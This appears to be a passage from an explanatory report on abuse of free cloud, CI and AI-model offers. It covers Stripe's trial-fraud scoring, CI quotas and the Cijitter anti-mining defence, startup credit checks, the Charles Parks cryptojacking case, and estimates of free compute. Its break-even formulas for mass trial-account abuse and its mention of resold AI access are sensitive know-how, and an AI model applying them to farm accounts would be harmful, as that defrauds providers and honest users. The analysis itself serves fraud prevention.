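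Other scores compare the account with earlier ones. Stripe handles payments for many companies, so it can recognise a card that has already been used for trials elsewhere. Lin and Wang list some of the signs it uses, including whether the card's earlier trials led to a paid subscription, whether charges to it failed, whether it belongs to a virtual card brand, and whether the timing of the session looks odd. A business can also add its own customer data. According to Bakouch, early users of this option detected at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false alarms.

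In the first two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky free trials at four fast-growing AI businesses. Lin and Wang estimate that this prevented $4.4 million in compute costs, or $8 a trial. The real saving was probably smaller, because some blocked users will have got in with another card.

Subscription Insider reported a later figure of more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups blocked in one month at eight AI businesses. That is about 410,000 per business per month, compared with 69,000 in the earlier period. Abuse was growing, but the sixfold rise may partly reflect a wider definition, because the later figure is for sign-ups and the earlier one is for trials.

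The harm to honest users depends on what share of the blocked trials were really abusive, which statisticians call precision. Lin and Wang don't report it. They say Stripe predicts abuse with "90% accuracy", which normally means that 90% of all its decisions are right, including those to let people in.

Accuracy and precision can differ widely. Suppose 1,200 people sign up, of whom 200 are abusers and 1,000 are honest. A system that judges 90% of each group correctly will block 180 abusers and 100 honest users. Its accuracy is 90%, but its precision, the share of blocked users who are abusers, is only 64%. Letting everyone in would have an accuracy of 83%. If Lin and Wang meant precision, about 55,000 of the 550,000 blocked trials were not abusive.

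Stripe also reports that the number of legitimate transactions blocked at Anthropic fell by 83%. This figure covers payments, not free trials, and doesn't show how many people are still affected. It does show that false alarms were common enough at one large AI company to be counted.

Providers have reason to keep these checks light, because each extra step drives away some would-be customers. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* includes advice on adding controls without losing them. But providers have less reason to worry about turning away honest users who will never pay, such as students or open-source volunteers, because those users are worth less to them.

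### Limits on what a free account can do

Once an account is open, the provider can limit how much an abuser gets from it. Stripe recommends usage limits and keeping the most valuable features out of trials. GitLab says that in July 2021 it put a monthly quota of CI minutes on new public projects.

A low cap on free minutes can make even a weak sign-up check enough to deter miners. If a miner earns two cents from GitHub's 2,000 free minutes, GitLab's 400 would earn about 0.4 cents, which is less than the highest price of a solved puzzle. But with 400 minutes, a real project whose tests take 20 minutes can run them only 20 times a month, and an active project can need that many runs in a few days.

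An abuser can multiply a monthly allowance by opening more accounts, but a limit on simultaneous machines or requests slows down how fast each account can use its allowance, which gives the provider time to notice. This matters most for AI access, because an agent can use up a trial in minutes. However, these limits also prevent customers from testing a service under a realistic load during the trial.

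Google excludes GPUs from its free trial, which keeps miners away from faster hardware. This also makes the trial less useful to people who want to learn to train AI models.

A provider could also have a person approve each account. If each review took five minutes, GitHub would have needed 15 to 25 people working around the clock to keep up with PurpleUrchin's peak of three to five accounts a minute. Manual approval makes more sense for large grants, where applicants must explain how they will use the money, or at a small company such as SourceHut, which could consider requests for help one at a time.

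Providers also look for mining itself. LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* called undisguised mining on a CI service fairly easy to detect, but miners had learned to make it look like ordinary work. Honest jobs can look suspicious because building and testing a large program also keeps a processor busy for a long time. A provider that is sure an account is mining can close it. CircleCI banned accounts that broke its rules, according to Aqua Security.

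Ramiro Berrelleza, the head of Okteto, proposed detecting abuse automatically instead of ending free offers. The Record objected that some companies couldn't spare the resources to build such a system, and that it might not work. GitLab has nevertheless moved in this direction. In the plans it reviewed in 2025, it acknowledged that its measures against the 2021 attacks affected free and trial users, and called for finding and stopping abuse more proactively.

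### Slowing miners down

Li and colleagues, who traced miners on CI services, also designed Cijitter, a defence that slows mining without relying on bans. It monitors how a job uses the computer's memory. Mining software reads memory very often and at a steady rate for as long as it runs, while a build tends to switch between tasks such as downloading files, compiling code and running tests. Cijitter adds short delays when it detects the steady pattern, so it delays miners constantly but most builds only rarely.

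The delays also harm miners more than developers. A developer whose build finishes a minute late still gets the result, but a slowed mining machine makes fewer guesses and so earns fewer coins. Its answers can also arrive too late to be worth anything, because everyone has to move on to the next batch of payments once another miner wins.

In tests on benchmarks and common CI jobs, miners had an average "delay ratio" of 95.3%, ranging from 93.1% to 97.3%. The delay was less than 10% for 94.3% of the ordinary CI jobs.

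The study's poster doesn't define the delay ratio, which could mean two very different things. Suppose a job normally takes time *T* and Cijitter adds a delay *D*.

| If the delay ratio is | A mining job takes | Its speed falls to | Two cents of mining becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* ÷ (*T* + *D*), the share of the total time spent waiting | 21 times as long | 4.7% of normal | About 0.1 cents |
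| *D* ÷ *T*, the delay compared with the normal time | 1.95 times as long | 51% of normal | About 1 cent |

The share of total time is the more likely meaning, because Li and colleagues concluded that Cijitter makes mining unprofitable, and someone who pays nothing for the machine would be unlikely to stop mining just because it ran at half speed.

Nearly 6% of ordinary jobs were delayed by 10% or more. These delays may use up their owners' free minutes, because CI services count the time a job takes. If every job took 10% longer, 2,000 free minutes would cover jobs that normally take about 1,820, unless the provider subtracted the delay from the count.

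Cijitter wouldn't help an AI company, because a reseller's customers ask a model much the same questions as honest users do, and slower answers would annoy them no more than they would annoy honest users.

### When providers withdraw the offer

Several providers decided that checks and limits weren't enough or weren't worth the trouble. Most of the changes at CI services came within about nine months.

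| Provider | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | September 2020 | Announced limits on its free CI service |
| Travis CI | November 2020 | Put open-source projects on a limited number of credits |
| Azure Pipelines | February 2021 | Stopped giving open-source projects free grants |
| GitLab | May 2021 | Required a card from new free users |
| SourceHut | May–June 2021 | Required a paid account for CI |
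| Heroku | November 2022 | Ended its free plans |

The Record reported that miners had abused the free grants on Microsoft's Azure Pipelines in 2020 and that Microsoft didn't want to deal with the problem. Microsoft told free users to go to GitHub Actions, which it also owns and where GitHub was investing more in detecting abuse. Microsoft could thus keep offering free CI while protecting only one service from abuse.

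GitLab changed its card rule several times. It extended the rule to trial users after a week, and in January 2022 it dropped the requirement for users on projects with unused paid minutes. Smaller companies were less able to adjust in this way. According to The Record, GitLab could still afford a free CI service because of its size, whereas Travis CI and SourceHut said they were ending theirs to protect service for paying customers.

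There is less evidence of similar cuts at AI companies. Blockport's *One in Six New AI Accounts Appear Fraudulent, Stripe Says* reported in 2026 that startups were shortening free trials, limiting how fast people could use them and asking for payment details earlier. This is a general description rather than a count, but it is consistent with Stripe's figures on abuse.

AWS and GitHub have both made some of their free offers more generous since the start of 2024, so free compute hasn't shrunk everywhere. Large companies can spread the cost of fraud detection over many paying customers. Abuse therefore seems to have moved free compute towards the largest providers more than it has reduced the total.

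### What open-source projects and people without cards lost

The Record described the withdrawals as a poor solution for lone developers, who often have no employer or sponsor to pay for their builds. But a project willing to move could still build for free on GitHub. For most open-source projects, the lasting loss was probably the work of moving and a greater dependence on one company. That dependence matters because GitHub could also change its terms, and there are now fewer alternatives.

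People without cards lost more, because switching to another service with the same rule didn't help them. In 2021, GitLab said on its forum that they could either run CI jobs on their own computers or lose every GitLab feature that depends on CI. Running the jobs themselves is reasonable for experienced developers with a spare machine, but is likely to be difficult for a student with one old laptop.

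The rule applied only to new users, so it affected established projects mainly through newcomers. Hahnfeld (2021), in *Changes to GitLab CI, again*, explained it to the other developers of LilyPond, a free program for typesetting sheet music. A new contributor could still report problems, comment and submit code, but would have to enter card details before running tests on GitLab's shared machines.

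Requiring a card is a small obstacle for most people who have one, but it shuts out those who don't, such as a teenager or an adult with no bank account. GitLab reduced the problem by accepting debit cards as well as credit cards, but Microsoft's trial excludes prepaid cards, which are the easiest kind to get without a bank. No provider has published how many honest users gave up at this step, and people who leave a sign-up page seldom explain why.

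Asking only risky users for a card, as GitLab now does, seems fairer than asking everyone, but it may still burden the wrong people. Someone with a new email address, a shared internet connection and no payment history can get a risk score much like an abuser's. That person is also less likely than most to have a card to verify with.

### Proposed identity rules in the US

Cloud companies currently choose these checks themselves. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making one of them compulsory for companies that rent out servers, storage and networks over the internet, and for their foreign resellers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains that each company would need a "Customer Identification Program" with detailed procedures for identifying foreign customers. Companies would also have to report when foreign customers use their machines to train AI models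 that could help with cyberattacks.

The department's main concern was national security rather than free trials. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the proposal for the department, compared the proposal to the identity checks other industries already use against fraud, theft and terrorist financing. But a free virtual machine gives its user the same kind of access to a server as a paid one, and identifying each customer would make it easier to spot someone opening many accounts. Including resellers could also help with abuse at small companies that rent machines from a larger cloud and check their users less carefully.

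The rule would burden honest users in the US as well as abroad, because a provider would presumably have to ask everyone for some evidence of who they are to find out who is foreign. It would also leave out much of the AI access that people now resell, because chat assistants and coding tools don't rent out servers.

Companies and the public had until April 29, 2024 to comment on the proposed rule, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the text from March 2025. The rule doesn't appear to have become final since.

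## How are startup credits and research grants awarded, and how are they misused?

For their largest grants of free compute, providers rely more on checking who is applying than on puzzles and phone codes. AWS gives some startups up to $200,000 in promotional credit, 1,000 times the maximum for an ordinary new customer. Google's top award for AI startups, $350,000, is nearly 1,200 times its free trial. Founders can apply on their own for the smallest startup awards, which are only five to seven times the size of a trial, but for the large ones they usually need an investor or another organisation to vouch for them.

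### What the programmes offer

AWS's programme for startups, Activate, has two tiers. According to AWS (2026), a self-funded startup begins with $1,000 in credits, while one with a code from a partner organisation can apply for up to $200,000. The partners include thousands of accelerators (which coach and often fund young companies), venture capital firms and other groups that support startups. Google Cloud's *Extend your runway with support that grows with you* describes a similar division between startups that plan to raise venture capital and those that already have.

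Microsoft admits every startup through the same process and raises the credit in five steps, from $1,000 to $150,000. InnMind's *Microsoft for Startups*, a guide from a website that lists deals for founders, put the first step at only $200 in October 2026.

The US government runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines public supercomputers with services from private companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply.

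| Programme | Maximum | Who qualifies | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Activate, Founders tier | $1,000 at first, $5,000 over time | Self-funded startups under 10 years old with a working website | AWS | Usually 1–2 years |
| AWS Activate, Portfolio tier | $200,000 | Startups under 10 years old that have a partner's code and haven't reached their Series B (usually the third round of investment) | AWS, after the partner vouches for them | Usually 1–2 years |
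| Google Cloud, Start tier | $2,000 | Startups under 2 years old that plan to seek venture funding | Google | 1 year |
| Google Cloud, Scale tier | $200,000, or $350,000 for AI startups | Startups under 5 years old with recent venture funding | Google, using evidence of the investment | 2 years |
| Microsoft for Startups | $150,000, sometimes more with an investor's backing | Startups that verify their identity and registration, then use enough services | Microsoft, automatically for later steps | A two-year extension at the $25,000 step, according to InnMind |
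| NAIRR research projects | No fixed sum | Researchers at eligible organisations in the US whose work involves AI | At least two reviewers and a matching committee | 12 months |

AWS offers larger amounts to a few companies. AI startups can get more than $200,000 in credits by invitation only, and AWS's *Generative AI Accelerator Terms and Conditions* offered participants up to $1 million. Most startups get far less. Activate has given out over $8 billion since 2013, and more than 350,000 startups have joined, according to AWS (2026). That averages about $23,000 per startup.

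Google's maximum also includes second-year credits, which a startup gets only by spending its own money. In the first year, credits cover all of a startup's use up to $100,000, or $250,000 for an AI startup, and this is the most it can get without paying anything. In the second year, they cover 20% of its use, up to another $100,000. To get the full second-year amount, a startup would have to use $500,000 of Google's services and pay $400,000 itself.

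To reach Microsoft's top level of startup credit, a company must use about $3,000 worth of services a month for around 60 days, spread over at least ten different services. Microsoft says the requirement is based on use rather than payments, so a startup may be able to qualify for more credit by using the credit it already has. Google Cloud has a similar arrangement for startups in one accelerator, which begin with $25,000 in credit and receive further benefits once they have spent 80% of it.

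AI companies also give out credits for their own models. OpenAI's startup credits require a referral from one of its partner funds, according to InnMind, and the credits stolen from METR came directly from an AI developer. Startups can also spend cloud credits on AI models. AWS credits cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. Google's credits cover its own Gemini models but not those of other companies.

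### Checks on documents and websites

For smaller awards, providers mostly check things an applicant can put online. AWS asks for a website and a business email address at the same domain, and its programme terms allow it to use software to collect information from the site when evaluating an application. Google Cloud requires the website, email address and billing account to share one domain. Microsoft may begin by verifying only a LinkedIn profile, and its second step is to confirm that the startup is a legally registered company.

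Matching domains show that the applicant controls a domain name, which costs a few dollars a year. Company registration is better evidence because it leaves an official record, but a registered company can still lie about what it does.

These checks also cause problems for honest founders. In August 2025, an applicant complained on Microsoft's community forum that the company was asking for documents they had already sent, such as tax invoices, bank statements or a registration certificate. Another reported being rejected because their LinkedIn profile belonged to an account for an earlier startup. Such a rule stops one person from collecting credits for several invented companies, but it also excludes founders who are trying again after their first company failed.

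After the second step, Microsoft measures use instead of checking documents. It looks for steady use of several services over about two months and doesn't count one-time spikes. This would hinder someone who wanted to take the credit and disappear quickly. But steady use shows only that the machines are busy, as they always are in a mining operation.

### People who vouch

The large awards depend more on a referral from an organization that knows the applicant. An AWS partner gives its startups a confidential code to enter in the application. AWS's rules require the partner to confirm that each applicant belongs to it, reject fraudulent applicants promptly, and keep the code from spreading. AWS can suspend a code that an ineligible applicant has used. Microsoft's investor route similarly uses a referral code from a venture capital firm, accelerator, incubator or university in its network.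 Microsoft doesn't publish the list of participating investors, which makes it harder for an outsider to know which one to falsely claim a connection with.

Google asks for links to public reports of the investment. If a startup is keeping its plans secret, its investor has to confirm the funding instead. Money from friends and family, angel investors, crowdfunding or government grants doesn't qualify a startup for the larger tier.

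An outside investor is hard to fake, and one that has invested its own money in a company has probably examined it more closely than a cloud provider would. The partner also has a reason to screen applicants, because if it lets fraudulent ones through, AWS may cut off credits for all of the partner's startups or remove it from the programme. When an applicant supplies only a website or a phone number, no partner faces that penalty.

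A partner's endorsement is more reliable when the partner knows the startup well, but not all of AWS's partners are investors. InnMind, a membership site, tells its members that they can apply to AWS using its partner code. Such a site may check its members carefully, but it lacks an investor's financial reason to do so. Partners also want to attract startups, and offering credits helps them do that. AWS forbids them to present the credits as a guaranteed benefit without its approval.

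This system puts founders without connections at a disadvantage. A self-funded startup can receive at most $5,000 from AWS, while a startup with a partner can apply for up to $200,000. The gap is smaller at Microsoft, where a startup with no investor can still work its way up to $150,000.

### How research grants differ

A research proposal to NAIRR is under three pages long and has to describe the scientific goal, the team and the computing it needs. At least two reviewers judge whether the plan is feasible and whether the team has the experience to carry it out. A committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies machines or services then matches the project to what is available, and may change the amount.

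Applicants have to justify the amount they request. Dahan and colleagues advise them to test their programs first and show their calculations. In their example for a university course, 150 students each need a GPU for 10 hours a week over two weeks, so the teacher requests 3,000 GPU hours.

The process is slow compared with a free trial. Reviewers decide by the end of the month on requests that arrive by the 15th, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, but Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months for notification and another one to three weeks to set up access. People who want to try one machine for up to three months can use a quicker route. They fill in an online form, can add a one-page document, and wait no more than two weeks for the review.

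NAIRR awards include access to commercial AI models. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* lists credits for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. As of January 2026, contributions from AWS and Google Cloud were paused.

NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to ExecutiveGov. It is now becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced a new operations centre that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. Google lends researchers its AI chips through the TPU Research Cloud, and the European Union gives researchers and companies time on public supercomputers.

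A fraudster would find a NAIRR grant harder to get than a startup credit, and less useful. The lead researcher must be affiliated with a real organisation, report progress and make the results openly available, and NAIRR publishes their name with details of the award. A researcher who meets these conditions could still run other work on the machines, but would risk their career by doing so.

Cloud companies' own research grants have lighter conditions. AWS awards its research credits competitively and still requires a credit card. The credits last a year and cover only academic research or research-focused projects, not a university's administrative computing.

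### Charles Parks and the training company

Charles O. Parks III, a Nebraska man who promoted himself online as a cryptocurrency expert, is the best-documented case of someone talking cloud companies into special treatment. From January to August 2021, he obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York).

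Parks opened accounts under several names and used email addresses from two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously", but neither the training company nor the students existed. Because of stories like this, the providers gave him higher levels of service and let him delay paying. When they asked about unusual usage and overdue bills, he made excuses.

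According to the indictment, which Reddick cites in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, Parks had five accounts at one of the providers. Twice, after the provider suspended an account for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", he was using a new one within a day.

Prosecutors didn't name the providers, but said one was based in Seattle and the other in Redmond, Washington. DCD, which covers the data-centre industry, concluded that they were probably Amazon and Microsoft. The Seattle company lost $2.5 million and the Redmond company more than $969,000.

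In December 2024, Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. On August 15, 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day. He also had to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz he had bought with the proceeds. The court postponed deciding how much he must repay the providers.

Prosecutors haven't said how much of the $3.5 million was unpaid bills and how much came from the privileges. The two can't really be separated, because the privileges included deferred billing, which let the unpaid bills grow. TechRadar's *Crypto miner arrested for skipping on millions in cloud server bills* treats the whole sum as unpaid fees, and none of the prosecutors' three announcements mentions promotional credits. Parks's case is therefore closer to PurpleUrchin's unpaid "Play and Run" accounts, and his $3.5 million shouldn't be counted in any total for free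 compute.

His case is still relevant to startup credits, because a false applicant for credits would tell the same kinds of lies. The companies he named existed and his email addresses matched their domains, so he might well have passed checks on domains and company registration. An investor or accelerator that had to vouch for the training company would have been more likely to notice that it had no students.

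A few trusted accounts can also yield much more than a mass of anonymous ones. Parks used a handful of accounts to get machine time worth more than twice the rough estimate for PurpleUrchin's 130,000.

Parks also earned far more from each dollar of computing. Reddick values his coins at over $970,000, or about 28 cents per dollar of machine time, while Sysdig estimates that other miners earned less than two cents. Parks was mining during the price boom of 2021, and one of his coins was Ether, the currency of Ethereum, which miners could produce efficiently on GPUs. His higher level of service may have included GPUs, though prosecutors don't say. Ethereum stopped rewarding computation in 2022, so a miner with the same accounts today would probably earn much less.

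### Resale and use for other purposes

AWS's terms for promotional credit forbid recipients to sell, rent or transfer it. A credit is void if someone sells it or opens an account only to get it, and credits don't normally cover cryptocurrency mining. AWS can ask recipients for documents proving that they kept to the terms, and anyone who didn't must reimburse AWS for the credit they used. Google may turn away any company that mines cryptocurrency.

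The ban on resale has an obvious reason now that credits pay for AI models, because recipients could sell that access for money. The reseller Poison Claude charges 5–15% of the official price. At that rate, access bought with a $200,000 award would sell for $10,000 to $30,000. That is a lot for one application, though a fraudster would first have to get past a partner and then sell the access before AWS noticed.

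Resale may also be hard to tell from ordinary business. A startup with a chatbot built on Claude sends its customers' questions to the model and pays with its AWS credits, as AWS hopes it will. A reseller also passes customers' requests to the model and pays with credits, but it has no product of its own.

There is some evidence that fraudsters target these programmes. Anthropic counted its startup programme among those they exploited most, but didn't say how many awards were involved or what they were worth.

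The shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that credit fraud is rare. AWS's guides to Activate give the total credit it has awarded, but not how many applications it has rejected as fraudulent or how much credit it has cancelled. Its terms also forbid recipients to make public statements about their credits without its permission. The Parks case became public because Parks left two companies with large unpaid bills, which gave them reason to involve the police. Misused credits leave no unpaid bill, and the provider can cancel what is left without telling anyone.

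## How much compute can be had without spending money?

Even without a startup or research award, someone who signs up once for each of the main offers, within the rules, can get enough processor time to run about four or five processors nonstop for the first year. Free time on graphics chips adds roughly the equivalent of 11 days on one H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use.

The total across all users is far bigger. Public projects on GitHub used as much free machine time in 2025 as 21,900 computers running all year. Someone who opened enough trial accounts could, in theory, collect allowances worth as much as the rent on an AI server. But thousands of small allowances can't do most of the work of such a server.

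### Processor time for one honest person

A credit buys a number of hours equal to its value divided by the hourly price, and a standing allowance adds the same number of hours every month. Over the first year, one person gets

hours = *C*₁/*p*₁ + *C*₂/*p*₂ + … + 12 × (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …)

where each *C* is a trial credit, each *p* is that provider's hourly price, and each *h* is a monthly allowance in hours. Processor time, GPU time and tokens need separate sums, because a person can't exchange one for another.

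Suppose a machine with two ordinary processors rents for 10 cents an hour, a fairly typical price, or 5 cents per processor-hour. The trial credits from Google, Microsoft and AWS come to $700. Oracle was offering another $300 for 30 days in 2024, and the table assumes it still does.

| Offer | Allowance | Processor-hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Four trial credits | $1,000 in total | 20,000 |
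| Oracle's free Arm machine | Two processors at all times | 17,500 |
| Google's two services for running code and AI agents on demand | 50 processor-hours a month each | 1,200 |
| Google's build service | 2,500 minutes a month on two processors | 1,000 |
| GitHub's CI service, private projects | 2,000 minutes a month on two processors | 800 |
| GitLab's CI service | 400 minutes a month, assuming two processors | 160 |
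| Total | | About 40,700 |

A processor running nonstop provides 8,760 hours a year, so the total equals 4.6 processors, worth about $2,000 at the assumed price. Many laptops have more processors than that, although few people run them day and night. In the second year, without the credits, the total falls to 20,700 hours, or 2.4 processors. The table leaves out the tiny machines that Google and Oracle also give away, which each provide only a fraction of a processor.

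Using all of it would take some effort. Microsoft's and Oracle's credits last 30 days, so spending both in the same month would require running about 14 processors nonstop. Google's monthly allowances continue after its trial only if the user upgrades to a paid account.

Most of the standing total comes from Oracle. Its allowance is now 1,500 processor-hours and 9,000 gigabyte-hours of memory a month, according to Linuxiac's *Oracle Quietly Cuts Free Tier Ampere A1 Resources in Half*. That is enough to run two processors and 12 GB of memory nonstop. Until June 15, 2026, the allowance was twice as large. InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026) reported that Oracle changed the numbers in its documentation without telling customers, some of whom found out when their machines shut down. By the same arithmetic, the change cut the standing total for one person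 by nearly half, from about 38,200 processor-hours a year to 20,700.

The table also leaves out GitHub's free machines for public projects, because they have no monthly limit to add. One four-processor machine running all year would supply 35,000 processor-hours, almost as much as everything in the table combined. Building and testing a legitimate project rarely takes that much.

### Graphics chips

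Like Google, AWS keeps GPUs out of its trial. AWS's *Track your Free Tier usage for Amazon EC2* lists six types of machine that are eligible for new free accounts, all small and none with a GPU. AWS also blocks free accounts from services that would use up the whole credit at once. Upgrading gives access to the bigger machines, but even if all $1,000 of the trial credits could pay for H100s at AWS's October 2026 price, they would rent only one chip for a week.

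People who want a free GPU usually use a notebook service, which lets them write and run code in a web page. Sarı's *6 Free Cloud GPUs* compared three of these in November 2026, as well as one service for AI demos and two that give credits.

| Service | GPU | Free allowance | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Two T4s with 16 GB of memory each | Typically 30 hours a week, up to 12 hours at a time | Phone verification |
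| Google Colab | Varies with demand | Up to 12 hours at a time, with no published quota | Google may end a session early |
| Paperspace | One M4000 with 8 GB | Up to 6 hours at a time, when a machine is free | Notebooks are public |
| Hugging Face ZeroGPU | A share of an RTX Pro 6000, with 48 GB | 5 minutes a day | Runs only inside demo apps |
| Lightning AI | A choice, up to the H200 | $5, and $25 more after adding a card | Phone verification |
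| Modal | A choice, up to the B300 | $30 a month | Payment method |

Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, offers the most free time that a user can plan on. Its 30 hours a week add up to 1,560 hours a year, or 3,120 T4-hours if Kaggle counts a session with two T4 chips once rather than counting each chip separately. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does the calculations that AI models rely on about 15 times as fast as a T4, which dates from 2018. A year of Kaggle therefore equals roughly 205 H100-hours, if both kinds of chip run at full speed.

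The credits from Lightning and Modal come to $390 in the first year. That would buy another 65 hours at $5.97 an hour, AWS's October price for one H100, although both companies set their own prices. Together with Kaggle, this makes about 270 H100-hours, or 11 days on one H100. ZeroGPU adds 30 hours a year on a more modern chip, usable a few minutes at a time.

Colab can't be included in the total because Google's *Colaboratory Frequently Asked Questions* gives no quota. It describes free access to GPUs as "heavily restricted", with limits that change over time. Google gives priority to people who are actively programming and may end some other kinds of free use without warning. Google also used to give students and staff at US universities a free year of Colab's paid version, but it no longer accepts new sign-ups.

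### Tokens

Free access to AI models is the hardest of the three to add up, because many plans count requests rather than tokens, and a request can be almost any size. GitHub's free coding assistant allows 50 chat requests a month. That is 100,000 tokens at 2,000 per request, or 10 million at 200,000 per request, which a question about a large program could need. The higher figure may not be attainable, because providers can limit the length of a free request.

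Trial credits can't always be used to buy tokens either. Google's $300 credit doesn't cover the standard Gemini interface or other companies' models that Google offers as a ready-made service.

An honest person could also produce tokens by running a small open model on a free GPU. If a model on one T4 writes 30 tokens a second, 3,120 hours a year would yield about 340 million tokens. Because the model has to be small enough to fit on the chip, those tokens are worth less than the same number from a leading model would cost.

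### The size of the pool

Few providers publish how much compute they give away, but GitHub does, at least for public projects. Those projects used 11.5 billion free minutes in 2025. A year has 525,600 minutes, so that equals about 21,900 machines running without a break, or about 87,500 processors if all of them were GitHub's usual four-processor Linux machines.

GitHub's figure of $184 million seems to rest on the same assumption. It works out to 1.6 cents a minute, exactly the older price for a four-processor Linux machine in a guide from the publisher Packt. Some of the minutes must have been used on Windows or Apple machines, which cost more, so the real list-price value was probably somewhat different.

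GitHub's price also covers more than the machine. Renting the same number of processors from an ordinary cloud company at 5 cents per processor-hour would have cost about $38 million, a fifth of GitHub's figure. For comparison, AWS has awarded startups an average of roughly $600 million a year in credits since 2013, though the startups may not have used them all.

A pool this large can hide a lot of abuse. One per cent of it would be 115 million minutes, enough to keep 219 machines running all year. GitHub says its CI service, including paid use, handles 71 million jobs a day, up from about 23 million in early 2024. If one job in 10,000 were abusive, GitHub would have to find 7,100 abusive jobs among them every day.

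Honest users leave much of what GitHub offers unused. When GitHub announced new prices in December 2025, it estimated that they would raise the bill for 0.09% of the individuals who had used its CI service for private projects in the previous month and lower it for 2.8%. Almost anyone paying for machine time should have seen some change, so about 97% were presumably staying within their free minutes. This is part of why GitHub can afford the offer. Multiplying the number of accounts by the full allowance would greatly overstate honest use, but abusers have every reason to use each account's full allowance.

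### Many accounts

The profit formula from the PurpleUrchin case also works for trials, once it allows for accounts that the provider closes early. Leaving out fixed costs, the net value is

*N* × (*v* × *s* − *c*)

where *N* is again the number of accounts and *c* the cost of opening one, *v* is the value of the allowance on each, and *s* is the share of it that the abuser manages to use.

Stripe's estimate of the compute costs it saved four AI companies gives a *v* of about $8 a trial. Suppose a server with eight AI chips, a common unit for serious AI work, rents for $20 an hour, or $480 a day. An abuser would need 60 fully used trials a day to get compute worth the same amount, or 600 if they used only a tenth of each.

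Twenty dollars is well below what AWS now charges for current chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which covers GPU servers reserved in advance, listed eight H100s at $41.53 an hour in most US regions in August 2026. By October the price was $47.76, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). The table shows how many $8 trials a day match the rent on different servers.

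| Server | Price per hour | Trials a day if fully used | Trials a day if a tenth is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s at AWS, August 2026 | $11.80 | 35 | 354 |
| Eight H100s at the lowest price IntuitionLabs found | $11.92 | 36 | 358 |
| Assumed price | $20.00 | 60 | 600 |
| Eight H100s at AWS, October 2026 | $47.76 | 143 | 1,433 |
| Eight B200s at AWS, August 2026 | $98.84 | 297 | 2,965 |

The H100 appears twice because its price varies so much between providers. IntuitionLabs found the chip for $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace, and for $6.98 at Microsoft. Prices also change quickly. AWS's price for the eight-chip server rose by half in about a year and a half, from $31.46 in March 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rents and linked it to a surge in demand from AI companies. When rents rise and trial credits stay the same,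 an abuser needs more accounts to match the cost of the same server.

1,433 trials a day is only about one a minute. At its peak, PurpleUrchin opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. If a tenth of each $8 trial were used, that rate would yield as much value as three to five H100 servers cost. But AI companies now check sign-ups more closely than GitHub did in 2022.

### How much the assumptions matter

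The cost of opening an account hardly affects the result until *s* becomes very small. Together, a code sent to a US phone number and a solved puzzle cost about 27 cents, so with an $8 trial the abuser breaks even when *s* is 3.3%. If the provider accepted only Japanese numbers, at $4.93 a code, the abuser would have to use 62% of each trial to break even.

The formula treats *s* as fixed, but it probably falls as *N* grows, because a thousand similar accounts are easier to notice than ten. Suppose an abuser with 100 accounts uses half of each trial and makes about $370 after costs. With 10,000 accounts, the provider catches on sooner, and the abuser uses only 5% of each trial and nets about $1,350, less than four times as much from 100 times as many accounts. If *s* fell to 3%, the abuser would lose about $250. A provider can therefore make large-scale abuse unprofitable by catching most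 accounts early, even if it misses some.

Lin and Wang based the $8 figure on the companies' costs, not on list prices. It may also be an average that already includes trials that would have been barely used. If so, multiplying by a tenth counts the low usage twice, and the number of trials needed is closer to the "fully used" column. The sample of four fast-growing AI companies also isn't representative. At the company that spent $25 on each trial, 46 fully used trials a day would match the H100 server.

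A more basic problem is that a trial at one of these AI companies gives the user a product built on somebody's model, which can't be turned directly into an H100. The abuser would have to sell the access and rent the server with the money. Dekker found a price of six cents on the dollar for one kind of Claude access, so a trial is worth far more to someone who wants the tokens than to someone who wants the chips. At that price, paying for the server would take about 2,400 fully used trials a day, or 24,000 if the abuser could sell only a tenth of each. Even assuming that no middleman takes a share, 24,000 a day is more than three times PurpleUrchin's highest rate.

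### Why the sum overstates what scattered machines can do

Free machines are more like a very large number of small computers than the one big computer that a combined total implies. This is a disadvantage for most AI work.

The first difficulty is memory. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer has to hold all of them in fast memory to run it. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes, which is about half a byte after heavy compression. The 16 GB on a T4 can therefore hold at most 32 billion parameters, and in practice fewer, because the model also needs working space. As Sarı points out, a model too big for one T4 can run on two only with software that divides it between them.

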